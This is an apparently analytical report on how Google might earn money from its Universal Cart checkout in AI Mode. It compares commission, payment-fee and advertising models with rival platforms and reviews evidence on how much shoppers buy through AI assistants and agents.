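Google has not announced any charge to retailers for a sale made with that "Buy" button. It could earn money from such a sale through a commission, a payment fee, adverts and paid offers around the purchase, or data that makes its other adverts worth more. As far as outsiders can tell, only the adverts bring in revenue today.

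| Source of revenue | Does Google charge for it now? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on the sale | Apparently not | Google's guides for retailers list no commission |
| Payment fee | Apparently not | The retailer's own payment company charges the card |
| Adverts and paid offers | Yes | Google sells them through Google Ads |
| Purchase data | Not separately | Google keeps order records but has announced no charge for using them |

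### Commission and payment fees

There is little public evidence on whether Google charges a commission. When Google announced its checkout in January, Search Engine Journal noted that the company had given no details of fees. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube*, found that these details were still missing nine months later. Google's published Q&A for retailers covers payments, ranking, customer data and legal terms, but not commission. In 2020 Google advertised its zero commission as a reason to join. It has made no such promise this time, perhaps to keep the option of charging later, and it may already have private terms with large retailers.

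Hospitality Net's *Placement, not commission*, an opinion article, reports that Google takes no cut of bookings made through its new hotel checkout and charges for placement instead.

Google's executives have also described a business that doesn't need a share of the sale. Suresh Ganapathy, who manages Google's consumer shopping products, told Daniela Ginzburg (2026) of the Israeli news site ynet in July that Google had always seen itself as the intermediary and not the shop. "Always" is an overstatement, since Google was recruiting sellers for its own marketplace as recently as 2020. But Matt Madrigal, who then ran Google's merchant shopping business, expressed a similar view in 2021 when he told Retail TouchPoints, "We’re indifferent on where the shopping journey ends".

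Payment fees look even less promising. At a common US rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, the retailer's payment company would take $3.78 on the $120 suitcase from the earlier example. Nothing in Google's guides for retailers gives Google a share of that fee.

Google might get a share in future. Payment Expert's *Search shop pay Google now owns the whole funnel* (2025) argued that Google Pay handles so many purchases that Google could negotiate lower transaction fees or steer shoppers towards cheaper ways to pay. Google could then keep part of the saving. But the sums would be small. US banks reportedly pay Apple 0.15% of each credit card purchase made through Apple Pay. At that rate, Google would earn 18 cents on the suitcase, less than many retailers pay for a single click.

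### What other platforms charge

A commission could earn Google much more. The marketplace rates below come from the companies' published 2025 fees for US sellers, and most vary by product type.

| Platform | Typical charge | On a $100 order |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% to 15% | $8 to $15 |
| eBay | About 13.6% plus 40 cents | About $14 |
| Etsy | 6.5%, plus listing and payment fees | About $10 |
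| TikTok Shop | 6% | $6 |
| ChatGPT checkout (withdrawn) | About 4%, plus payment fees | Just over $7 |
| Google Shopping Actions (2018–2020) | 12% on average | $12 |

OpenAI's rate is the closest comparison, because its checkout also left the sale and delivery to the retailer. *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2025) described the launch as a direct challenge to Google. Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce* put merchants' total cost at more than 7% of each sale. Shopify's payment service, which merchants had to use, took about $3.20 of a $100 order, leaving roughly $4 for OpenAI. The rate is weak evidence of what retailers will accept, because OpenAI withdrew the checkout within about six months.

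Amazon can charge more than Google because its commission covers card processing and it answers to the customer when something goes wrong. Google leaves both jobs to the retailer. It would probably struggle to charge 15% for a checkout that many retailers have so far received for free, and 5% is a more realistic starting point than 10%.

### How much people would have to buy

Suppose that Google wanted commission to make up for the whole slowdown in Search. This is an illustration, because Google has set no such target. To replace the $2.83bn that Search would have added in the quarter at its earlier growth rate, Google would need, at a 5% commission:

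$2.83bn ÷ 0.05 = $57bn of purchases a quarter

With an average order of $100, that is about 6 million orders a day. The US Census Bureau estimated US online retail sales at about $310bn in the third quarter of 2025, so Google would need to handle around 18% of them. The share would be slightly smaller now, because online sales have grown since. Universal Cart is available only in the US, so American sales are the right comparison for now.

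The whole slowdown is too large a target, however, because AI Mode caused only part of it and currency accounts for another part. Alphabet (2026) reported that its total revenue grew by 24% in the second quarter but by 23% at constant exchange rates, so a weaker dollar supplied about one point of growth. Search Engine Journal reported that Schindler had mentioned a "strong FX tailwind" in the first quarter too. If Search benefited as much as the rest of the company, its underlying growth in the second quarter was closer to 16%, and the shortfall in the third quarter was about $2.3bn.

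The earlier rough estimate left at most one point of growth, or $570m a quarter, for AI Mode and the smaller causes together. Replacing that is a much easier task:

| Revenue to replace each quarter | Purchases at 4% | Purchases at 5% | Purchases at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.83bn (all five points) | $71bn | $57bn | $28bn |
| $0.57bn (one point) | $14bn | $11bn | $5.7bn |
| Share of US online retail, all five points | 23% | 18% | 9% |
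| Share of US online retail, one point | 4.6% | 3.7% | 1.8% |

The bottom row describes a mid-sized marketplace, which Google has never had but could plausibly build. The row probably makes AI Mode look better than it is, because the one point excludes whatever AI Mode was already costing Google before the third quarter.

Another difficulty is that much of Google's search revenue has nothing to do with goods. Insurers, lawyers, banks and software companies buy search adverts, and people don't hire lawyers through Universal Cart. If AI Mode reduces clicks on those adverts, Google will have to recover the money from the same kinds of advertiser or earn enough extra from shopping to cover the loss. Adding hotels and restaurant deliveries would widen the range of purchases somewhat.

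### When a sale replaces a click

These figures also assume that every purchase brings in extra money. But someone who buys a suitcase on Google's pages may have otherwise clicked on an advert for one, and Google would have charged for the click. The commission has to be high enough to replace that lost revenue:

break-even commission = cost per click ÷ (conversion rate × order value)

If a retailer pays Google $0.60 a click, sells to 3% of the people who click and has an average order of $100, a hundred clicks earn Google $60 and produce three orders worth $300 in total. Google would need a 20% commission to earn the same $60 from those orders. A 5% commission would earn it $15.

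The three inputs are illustrative, and the answer changes a good deal with them:

| Cost per click | Conversion rate | Order value | Break-even commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | 3% | $100 | 20% |
| $0.60 | 6% | $100 | 10% |
| $0.60 | 3% | $400 | 5% |
| $1.20 | 3% | $100 | 40% |

In practice the inputs move together, so the middle two rows favour commission less than they seem to. A shop that sells to twice as many of its visitors can afford to pay twice as much for each of them, and so can its competitors. If they all bid more, the cost per click rises and the break-even commission moves back towards 20%.

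A retailer's profit margin limits how much it can pay Google. If the retailer makes $25 on a $100 order before advertising, a click with a 3% chance of a sale is worth 75 cents to it. At 60 cents a click, it spends 80% of its 25% margin on clicks, which is again 20% of the order value. The break-even commission is therefore the share of sales revenue that a retailer already spends on Google's adverts. Where competition for adverts is strong, that share will usually be well above 5%.

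A shop's advertising spend can even exceed its margin on a sale. Search Engine Journal gives the example of a shop that spends $30 on adverts to win a customer who buys a $50 product. This equals a 60% commission, far higher than that of any marketplace in the table. The shop accepts this because it hopes to sell the customer something else later.

At a 5% commission, an order would cost a retailer $5 instead of the $20 it now spends on clicks. The retailer could therefore welcome the lower cost, which is also why Google should hesitate to offer such a commission.

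Not every purchase replaces a click, so what matters is how many do:

change in revenue per order = commission − (share of orders that replace advert sales × advert revenue per order)

If Google earns a $5 commission on each checkout order and $20 on each order that comes through an advert, it gains as long as fewer than a quarter of the checkout orders would otherwise have come through adverts. With no commission, which appears to be the current arrangement, Google loses money on every checkout order that replaces one from an advert, unless the checkout helps it in some other way.

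If AI Mode would have shown no advert, or one that the shopper would have ignored, Google loses no click and the whole $5 is extra. Any money Google lost when she chose AI Mode over an ordinary search was lost before she pressed "Buy". A commission therefore suits the part of AI Mode where advertising works worst. However, the places where AI Mode had no adverts at all were outside the US, and Universal Cart is not available in those places. In the US, Google would need to know which shoppers were unlikely to click on an advert. It could estimate this from its own data, but it would find it hard to explain to retailers why only some orders carried a commission.

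### Adverts that end in a purchase

Google can avoid the problem by both selling the advert and completing the purchase. Direct Offers, its pilot for discounts in AI Mode, is the clearest example. A retailer tells Google which discounts it will give, and Google's software uses the conversation to decide when a shopper is ready to buy and might need one. The Decoder's *Google brings personalized discounts to AI search and launches open commerce protocol* treated these adverts, rather than UCP, as the real news of the January launch. By May, according to PYMNTS, retailers that used UCP could include Google's checkout in Direct Offers, so a shopper could accept a paid offer without leaving the conversation.

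A better checkout could also make ordinary adverts more valuable. Google tells retailers that its checkout may reduce abandoned purchases. Suppose it raised the conversion rate in the earlier example from 3% to 4%. Each click would then be worth $1.00 to the retailer instead of $0.75. If the retailer kept spending 80% of its margin on clicks, the price per click would rise from $0.60 to $0.80.

| From 100 clicks | Adverts | Commission | Total |
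|---|---|---|---|
| 3% buy, no commission | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| 4% buy, no commission | $80 | $0 | $80 |
| 4% buy, 5% commission, click price unchanged | $60 | $20 | $80 |

The higher click price would earn Google as much extra revenue as a 5% commission, without Google negotiating a new fee with any retailer, because the retailers would raise their own bids. This result depends on the invented numbers and on competition forcing the bids up. The improvement in conversion is also a guess, because Google has not published conversion rates for its checkout.

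One more conversion in every hundred clicks would not close AI Mode's gap in the earlier example, where an AI Mode search earned 4 cents and an ordinary one 6 cents. If the gap came entirely from fewer clicks, the price of the remaining clicks would have to rise by half. For that, the conversion rate would need to rise from 3% to 4.5%, which is a large increase to expect from a checkout page. Some of it might come from AI Mode sending retailers people who have already decided what to buy.

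The checkout could also lower what shops will pay for a sale. The shop that paid $30 to sell a $50 product was counting on later sales, and Search Engine Journal warned that the price might no longer make sense if the shop could not sell the customer other things or advertise to her again. Google tells retailers in its guidance that they keep the customer's details just as they would after a sale on their own websites. It also plans to let shoppers agree to marketing messages during checkout, which would help. But shoppers who never visit a shop's website still won't see the related products it displays there.

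Hospitality Net makes a broader case for charging for placement. When an agent narrows a thousand hotels to three, it has made the most important decision, and Google can charge for a place among the three without handling cancellations or refunds. The article argues that this is worth more than commission because several hotels can pay to be considered, while only one gets the booking. It is right that Google would avoid the costs of cancellations and refunds, but its revenue claim is less convincing, because a hotel that pays for placement and gets no bookings will soon pay less. In the long run, hotels' profits from bookings limit what they can spend on placement or commission.

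### What Google learns from the cart

Shopping data could raise the price of adverts even when the shopper buys nothing. If she abandons a cart on a retailer's own website, the retailer can usually show her adverts for the same products on other sites, which is called retargeting. When the cart is on Google, Google has the information about what she left in it instead of the retailer. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) predicted that this would change retargeting and how advertisers choose whom to reach.

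The data may be most useful for proving that an early advert worked. A shoe shop has little idea what a click from someone in the early stages of research is worth. Suppose it assumes that 1% of people who click after asking how to take up running will buy from it. At a profit of $25 a pair, it would pay up to 25 cents a click. If Google's order records showed that 2% eventually bought, the shop could pay up to 50 cents. This would address Ehsan's concern about the price of such clicks.

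Google keeps the records it would need. In its guidance to retailers, it commits to storing order details on a shopper's "My orders" page until the shopper asks it to delete them, but the guidance does not settle how far Google can use those details to sell adverts. Google already measures many sales by other means, such as tracking code on retailers' websites, so the cart would add to what it already knows. The extra revenue could be large or very small. It would appear in Alphabet's accounts as a higher cost per click, and the accounts would not show that the cart had caused the increase.

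### Is this a new business?

For now, Google's commerce plan is mainly a better way to sell adverts. Retailers that use its checkout pay Google for advertising, through a system they already know, and apparently pay nothing for the sale. Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's advertising and commerce business, said of the plan in February, "We are reinventing what an ad is" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Google Pushes AI Shopping Features in Search and Gemini Chatbot*).

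This undermines Webster's second premise, that Google's plan depends on a business model that is new to it. The premise would be right if Google needed commission to close the gap, but the calculations above suggest that commission at any likely rate would often earn less than the adverts it replaced. Google therefore has good reason not to charge commission while people still click on adverts.

The premise could become true later. If an agent buys running shoes on its own, within a budget, nobody will see an advert, and Google might then have to charge for the sale. That might not be entirely new, since Google let some advertisers pay per sale for product listings in 2010.

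Webster's doubts about Google's record still apply to part of the advertising plan, because a checkout can raise conversion rates only if people use it, and few people used Google's earlier ones.

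## Whether shoppers buy through AI assistants

Estimates of how much people buy through AI assistants vary enormously. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, credited AI with $67bn of sales worldwide in the week of Black Friday 2025. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20m of orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday a year later.

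Stripe handles only some of the world's online payments, but most of the difference comes from what the two companies counted. Salesforce included orders that AI had influenced, for example through product recommendations, while Stripe counted only orders that an agent placed.

People shop with assistants in three ways, and Google would earn money from each of them differently:

| What the shopper does | Example | How Google could earn from it |
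|---|---|---|
| Researches in the assistant | Asks which suitcases fit a large laptop | Adverts beside the answer |
| Clicks from the assistant to a shop | Follows a link and buys on the retailer's website | A paid click, if the link is an advert |
| Buys in the assistant | Presses "Buy", or lets an agent place the order | A commission, or higher prices for adverts |

It is already common for shoppers to research products with AI assistants, but they still rarely buy through them. The best-known US attempt to encourage such purchases lasted less than six months.

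### OpenAI's Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout for ChatGPT users in the US in September 2025. *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps* (Mishra, 2026) reports that Etsy, Walmart and Shopify signed up. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) describes how it worked. ChatGPT recommended products from across the web, and if the retailer had enabled Instant Checkout, the user could confirm delivery details and pay in the conversation. The retailer then shipped the order and handled returns and complaints, as it does under UCP.

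Shopify promised its merchants "no links or redirects, just seamless commerce" in an announcement quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2026). But its president, Harley Finkelstein, told an investor conference on 3 March 2026 that only around a dozen were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* reports that Shopify had earlier given a figure closer to 30. The two numbers are hard to reconcile, but both are tiny for a company that hosts millions of shops.

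OpenAI was not ready for many more. The Keyword reports that, as of February 2026, the company had no system for collecting state sales taxes and passing them on. US sales tax depends on where the buyer lives, so a $120 suitcase costs more in Chicago than in Portland, Oregon, which has no sales tax. Amazon, Shopify and eBay calculate the tax automatically. Value Added Resource's *OpenAI Hits Pause on “Buy in ChatGPT”* summarises a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI was also unprepared to detect fraud and keep stock information up to date.

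News of the withdrawal came on 4 March. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans*, said Instant Checkout was "moving to Apps", which are services that retailers run inside ChatGPT. According to Forrester, most retailers with such apps seemed to send people to their own websites to pay.

Forrester's surveys are the main evidence of how many people used Instant Checkout. Forrester reported that 8% of US online adults had used it as of October 2025, and that use stayed low until the service closed. Even 8% looks too high, because it would mean about 20 million people used the service within weeks of its launch, when few shops were available. Some respondents probably counted products they had researched in ChatGPT but bought elsewhere. The Information's sources said that users often asked what to buy but very rarely completed a purchase.

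### Too few buyers or too few shops?

Sales inside an assistant depend on how often people see something they can buy there, and on how often they then buy it:

purchases = product questions × share of answers with a "Buy" button × conversion rate

Instant Checkout had so few shops that only a very small share of answers included a button, which is enough to explain its low sales. But it doesn't explain why people who saw a button rarely used it. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) puts the button's conversion rate at less than 1%, compared with an industry average of 3% to 4%.

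Walmart's experience is the best evidence because it sold products both inside ChatGPT and through links to its own website. Its conversion rate inside ChatGPT was a third of the rate for purchases that required a click to its website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). American shoppers know Walmart well, so unfamiliarity with the seller can't explain the gap, which points to weak demand for buying in the chat. But this wasn't a controlled experiment, so the products may have differed, and people who follow a link may be keener to buy.

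Demand also depends on how good the checkout is. Walmart called Instant Checkout "rudimentary" and decided to put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT instead. In a pilot, people who used Sparky there reportedly bought at about 70% of the rate of those who went straight to Walmart's website. The figure for Instant Checkout was one third, although the baselines differ. Forrester, which cites the pilot, thought it was unclear whether Sparky would take payments itself.

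Many people in China have bought things through an AI assistant. By February 2026, Alipay's AI payment system had processed 120 million transactions, mostly for food and drink ordered in Qwen, Alibaba's AI app. Alibaba could connect Qwen to its own delivery marketplace, so it didn't have OpenAI's trouble recruiting merchants. These orders are good evidence that people will pay in a chat, though ordering lunch takes less thought than buying a laptop.

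Instant Checkout seems to have failed for both reasons, and Google has dealt with much of the supply problem. Retailers calculate their own tax under UCP. Universal Cart launched with sellers including Target and Walmart, and it keeps products from one visit to the next, which Walmart wanted Sparky to do. The low conversion rate at Walmart should worry Google more than anything else in OpenAI's experience.

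### Visits from assistants to shops

Many more shoppers click through to a shop. Adobe, whose software retailers use to analyse their visitors, bases its figures on more than a trillion visits to US retail websites. It counts a visit as AI traffic only when the shopper clicks a link in an AI service, so it leaves out people who take an assistant's advice and later go to the shop directly. GeekRadar's *Visits from AI tools to US shops more than doubled* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who spends half an hour asking a chatbot about computer monitors. The retailer sees no sign of this until the shopper follows a link.

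AI traffic on Cyber Monday 2026 was 91% higher than a year earlier, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Salesforce recorded a 123% rise around the same weekend, as International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reports. Growth was much faster the year before, when Adobe measured a 693% rise over the whole holiday season. The 2026 season runs until the end of December, so there is no matching figure yet.

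The slowdown is less dramatic than these percentages suggest. Adobe also gives a rise of 1,373% since 2024, and the two growth rates together imply the level in 2025:

| Cyber Monday | AI visits (2024 = 100) | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | |
| 2025 | 771 | 671 |
| 2026 | 1,473 | 702 |

AI services therefore added slightly more visits in 2026 than in 2025. The earlier percentages were so large because hardly anyone shopped this way in 2024. The podcast Retail Media Breakfast Club had pointed this out when Adobe reported an 805% rise for Black Friday 2025.

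The consultancy Bain found in November 2026 that AI assistants still supplied less than 1% of retailers' web traffic (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). Search adverts matter far more to retailers. Adobe attributed 31.5% of Cyber Monday's online revenue, about $4.9bn, to paid search, and that share had grown by 5% in a year.

However, visitors from AI services are unusually valuable. The September figures below come from *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026), and the others come from the Cyber Monday release.

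| AI visits compared with other visits | Cyber Monday 2025 | September 2026 | Cyber Monday 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate | 17% higher | 90% higher | 72% higher |
| Revenue per visit | 35% higher | 83% higher | 103% higher |

If three in 100 ordinary visits end in a purchase, a conversion rate 72% higher means that about five in 100 AI visits do.

On Cyber Monday, visitors from AI services spent 94% more time on shops' websites than other visitors and viewed 47% more pages, which suggests that they were still deciding what to buy. Their higher conversion rate may arise because people with only a vague interest never click through from an AI answer. In that case, AI services mainly send retailers the keener shoppers, many of whom would have bought anyway, and create fewer extra sales than the conversion rate implies.

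Either way, the figures are encouraging for advertising in AI Mode. In the earlier example, the price of a click had to rise by half to make up for the clicks lost in AI Mode. If visitors from AI Mode were 72% more likely to buy, shops could afford that increase. But Adobe's figures cover AI chat services and browsers in general, and Google's average cost per click rose by only 4% in the third quarter.

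### Why some sources find that AI shoppers buy less

The worst conversion figures, such as Walmart's, are for purchases made inside the assistant, whereas Adobe measures what people do after they leave it. Both sets of figures could be right, since shoppers may prefer to research products in ChatGPT and buy them from a shop they know.

Figures for people who click through can also differ depending on the comparison group. Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* found that visitors from AI search services bought nine times as often as those from social media during the 2025 holiday season. That is a low standard, because people on social media are often not shopping. Adobe compares AI traffic with all other traffic, including email and paid search. Walmart's 70% figure comes from a much tougher comparison, with people who went straight to its website, many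 of them presumably regular customers.

Suppose that 4.5% of AI visitors to a shop buy something. The other rates in this example are invented as well:

| Comparison group | Their conversion rate | AI visitors' conversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors from social media | 0.5% | Nine times as high |
| All other visitors | 2.6% | About 70% higher |
| Regular customers who come directly | 9% | 50% lower |

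A report that AI visitors convert 50% worse than others and a report that they convert 70% better could therefore both describe the same people. The most useful comparison for Google would be with people who click on its ordinary search adverts, but none of these sources includes it.

### Orders that agents placed

Agents placed a very small share of orders during the 2026 sales. Stripe's $20m was equal to about 0.05% of the $40bn in payments it processed over the same days in 2025. *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) gives a higher estimate from Bain, of 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value.

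Bain's two percentages imply that the average agent order is half the size of an ordinary one. Forter, which checks online orders for fraud, found that agent orders on its network were larger, averaging $218 against $98 for direct purchases (*Agentic BFCM*, 2026). The cheap meals that people order through Qwen may explain the difference, since Bain's estimate covers the whole world and Forter's covers only the merchants that use its service.

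Orders placed through AI agents are growing very fast. Forter counted 197 times as many between 26 and 30 November as in the 2025 peak season. Over roughly the same week, 53% of agent orders came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta introduced only in September. Shopify reported that sales through agents in its Shop app were 3.3 times as high on Black Friday as a year earlier, but gave no dollar amount.

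*AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that shoppers spent 95% more through agents on Black Friday than on the previous Friday, and that one in three of them was using an agent for the first time. Most shops sell more on Black Friday than a week earlier, so the 95% rise is weak evidence of lasting growth. The number of new users is more encouraging, though it is too early to know how many will stay. Stripe's Ernie Tedeschi told the New York Times that the technology was three months old and that people who used it seemed to be coming back.

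The agents still make a lot of mistakes. In the autumn, Visa sent 22 of them on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion, Wahba reports. Some agents never asked obvious questions, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Low use in 2026 may therefore be due as much to the agents' mistakes as to a lasting dislike of buying through them.

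### What shoppers tell surveys

Surveys find that many people use AI for shopping research but few want it to buy things for them. According to Wahba, 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that the National Retail Federation, a trade body, found 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI over the Black Friday weekend. Afterwards, *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reported that one in five had started their Cyber Week shopping with AI. The lower figure doesn't show that people changed their minds, because it covers only those who started with AI, while the 59% covers anyone who planned to use it at some point.

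The PYMNTS surveys that Webster relies on ask about several different things. Four of the results come from its study with Visa Acceptance Solutions, which covered more than 5,200 consumers in three countries:

- 6% want AI to fully automate the payment decision.
- 52% want no AI involvement in choosing how to pay for a $300 purchase.
- 22% would let an agent order automatically if they had 24 hours to cancel.
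- 39% reject autonomous purchasing under any conditions.

The 6% concerns how people pay, for example which card to use. A person could refuse to hand over that choice and still press "Buy" in AI Mode. The 39% is more relevant to agents that buy while the shopper is asleep, though the other 61% might accept such purchases under some conditions. Neither result is much of an obstacle to Universal Cart, because the shopper normally approves each order.

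PYMNTS found in April 2026 that 38% of consumers had used a dedicated AI platform for product research, compared with 41% in January, so there is no sign of growth. Forrester found much lower use in the US, at 18% in February 2025 and 19% in October. PYMNTS counted anyone who had ever tried such a platform, which may explain part of the gap.

### Have shoppers moved away from Google?

Webster's strongest claim about shoppers is that a third have completely replaced their old ways of finding products with AI. Her March column at one point applies this to all consumers, but PYMNTS makes clear elsewhere that it means a third of those who have tried AI for product discovery. The April figure was 35%. If that is also a share of the 38% of consumers who have tried AI for product discovery, it equals about 13% of all consumers.

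Even within this group, only 39% said they were using search engines less, or about 5% of all consumers. For the others, "fully replaced" seems to be a loose description. If 5% of people halved their searches, the total would fall by only about 2.5%, which is small enough to be consistent with the growth in queries that Alphabet reported in October.

Some of that growth may come from repeated searches for the same product. The research company SparkToro found that the share of Google searches leading to another Google search had risen by 7.2 percentage points, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*. Only 0.34% of searches moved into AI Mode during the study period, January to April 2026, so AI Mode can't have caused much of that increase. Adobe's finding that paid search gained share on Cyber Monday is better evidence that shoppers have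 stayed, because Adobe measured spending rather than searches.

### What AI Mode shows shoppers

Anyone who wants to buy in AI Mode first has to see a product there, and in July 2026 most shopping searches didn't show one. Productrise, a company that tracks the visibility of products in Google Shopping, ran more than 100,000 shopping searches in both ordinary search and AI Mode, comparing the results on the same day. The study lasted 21 days and covered the US and the United Kingdom. PPC Land (2026) reports the results:

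| | Ordinary search | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that showed any products | 88% | 23% |
| Average number of products, when there were any | 22.5 | 4.3 |
| Average across all searches | 19.8 | 1.0 |

The bottom row multiplies the two above it to give the main result, that AI Mode showed 95% fewer products. For example, a search for "neck cream" produced a row of products in ordinary search but only text and links to reviews in AI Mode.

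Productrise also found that only 0.8% of the products in ordinary search appeared in AI Mode for the same search. The overlap was small partly because AI Mode showed so few products. Even if all of them had also appeared in ordinary search, the overlap could not have exceeded about 5%, so the result doesn't establish that the two draw on different shops. In a follow-up that PPC Land covered, searches that produced products in both places showed an average of 3.9 in AI Mode, of which 0.94, or about one in four, were also in the ordinary results.

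The study probably understates what people see in practice, because Productrise typed in short keywords and asked no follow-up questions. Productrise argued that most people reach AI Mode this way, from the ordinary search box. But in Citation Labs' usability study of people choosing major purchases, *The Funnels New Gatekeeper* (2026), participants used natural language in 83% of AI Mode tasks and keywords in 15%. Natural-language requests tended to produce a full list of recommendations, which participants then accepted, often without considering brands that weren't on it.

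A short list that people accept could suit Google. Hugo Huijer, the founder of Productrise, expects people to click on each product in AI Mode more often than in ordinary search, and a retailer might pay a lot for one of four places. However, an answer with no products can't have a "Buy" button. Both Productrise studies predate Universal Cart's launch, and Google may have added more products since then so that people have something to put in the cart.

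Google has not published sales figures for Universal Cart. The nearest substitute is Forter's count of orders through UCP, in which Google accounted for 2% of agent orders on Forter's network in the week of Black Friday. Google's average order since September was $116, about half the average for all agents. The cart was only six weeks old by Black Friday, and the count excludes large retailers that don't use Forter.

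To make up for one percentage point of lost Search growth at a 5% commission, Google would need $11bn of purchases a quarter, or about 1.2 million $100 orders a day. Agents using Stripe placed about $5m of orders a day over the Black Friday weekend, roughly 4% of the daily amount Google would need. People make more than a billion shopping queries a day on Google, according to a post by Google employee Heiko Hotz, examined in *Google's Heiko Hotz pitches 60 billion listings as fuel for shopping agents* (Rijo, 2026). If a quarter of those queries come from the US, which is a guess, about one in 200 US queries would have to end in a purchase through Google.

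## Amazon, OpenAI and the other competitors

Amazon is unlikely to supply any of those orders, because it does not sell through Google's checkout. By most estimates it accounts for about 40% of US online retail sales, though Webster's March column in PYMNTS puts its share at more than 60% of all online sales. At a 5% commission, Google would need about 3.7% of US online sales, or roughly 6% of those outside Amazon, to replace one point of Search growth. To replace all five points, it would need about 30% of the sales outside Amazon.

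Google has competitors for those sales too. They differ mainly in which parts of a purchase they control.

| Company | First question | Product catalogue | Stored card | Delivery and returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Search, AI Mode, Gemini | 60 billion listings, many from retailers | Google Wallet | Retailers |
| Amazon | Its own site, Alexa | Its marketplace, plus other shops' products | Amazon account | Amazon, for most orders |
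| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Merchants' lists and the web | ChatGPT Wallet | Retailers |
| Walmart | Its own site, Sparky | Its own marketplace | Walmart account | Walmart, for most orders |
| Shopify | Little, apart from its Shop app | Products of the shops it hosts | Shop Pay | Those shops |
| Meta | Muse | Little of its own | Details that users give Muse | Retailers |
| TikTok Shop | Videos, before anyone asks | Its own marketplace | TikTok account | Sellers and TikTok |
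| Apple | Siri | None | Apple Pay and autofill | Retailers |

Amazon and Walmart can handle a purchase from the shopper's first question to the refund. Google and OpenAI are strong at answering the shopper's first questions but depend on retailers for the rest, so OpenAI is the competitor most like Google.

### Amazon's shopping agents

Rufus, Amazon's AI assistant, served 250 million shoppers in 2025, and its monthly users grew by 140% in a year, according to Webster's column. In May 2026 Amazon replaced it with Alexa for Shopping, which takes questions in the site's main search bar and can look for deals automatically, as Digiday's *Google’s latest commerce moves deepen the battle over agentic shopping* reports.

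Amazon said that people who used Rufus were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. That doesn't show that Rufus caused the extra purchases, because people who ask about a product may already be keener to buy it. But Amazon does have an advantage over ChatGPT, because its shoppers are already on a site that has their card and address. Walmart's low conversion rate inside ChatGPT suggests that this matters a lot.

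Amazon also helps people buy products it does not sell. Shop Direct, which it launched in February 2025, lists products from other shops' websites. By March 2026 it covered more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants. Shoppers can follow a link to the merchant's website. For some products, they can instead press Buy for Me, and an Amazon agent completes the purchase on that website with their main Amazon address and card. The merchant ships the product and handles any return.

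Amazon has the same accountability gap as Google on these orders. Webster considers Shop Direct more important than Rufus because Amazon can bring brands Prime subscribers who have a card on file and intend to buy. She is probably right about its appeal to brands, but her claim that every such transaction runs through Amazon's infrastructure is too strong, since the merchant still delivers the order.

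Forrester notes that some merchants objected to Buy for Me, and small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. In March 2026 Amazon began accepting product lists that merchants choose to send through three software companies, which should make it clearer which merchants have agreed to take part.

### Why Amazon blocks outside agents

Amazon sends its agent to other shops but tries to keep other companies' agents out of its own store. On 20 September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) described the block as part of a larger fight over who will control the customer relationship when agents buy things.

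Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said outside apps should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). She compared Muse to a food delivery app, which has to deal openly with the restaurants it takes orders for. Amazon also complained that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details and bypassed Amazon's personalised recommendations. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use people's passwords without seeing them. Hendrickson's rule is reasonable, but Amazon does not seem to have followed it with the small shops.

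Advertising gives Amazon another reason to block agents. Amazon earned about $56bn from adverts in 2024, largely from sellers who pay for prominent places in its search results, and a shopper who sends an agent may never see those places. The AI search company Perplexity has argued in court that Amazon wants to suppress a product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

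But Amazon would lose less from this than Google. A seller might pay Amazon a $12 commission and spend $6 on adverts for each $100 order. If an agent places the order and ignores the adverts, Amazon still keeps the $12, while Google, which apparently charges no commission, would earn nothing. The greater danger for Amazon is that the agent compares prices and buys from Walmart, in which case Amazon would lose the full $18.

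Blocking agents protects that $18 only if shoppers then go to Amazon themselves. If they let the agent buy elsewhere, Amazon loses the order. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, which suggests it expects shoppers to come.

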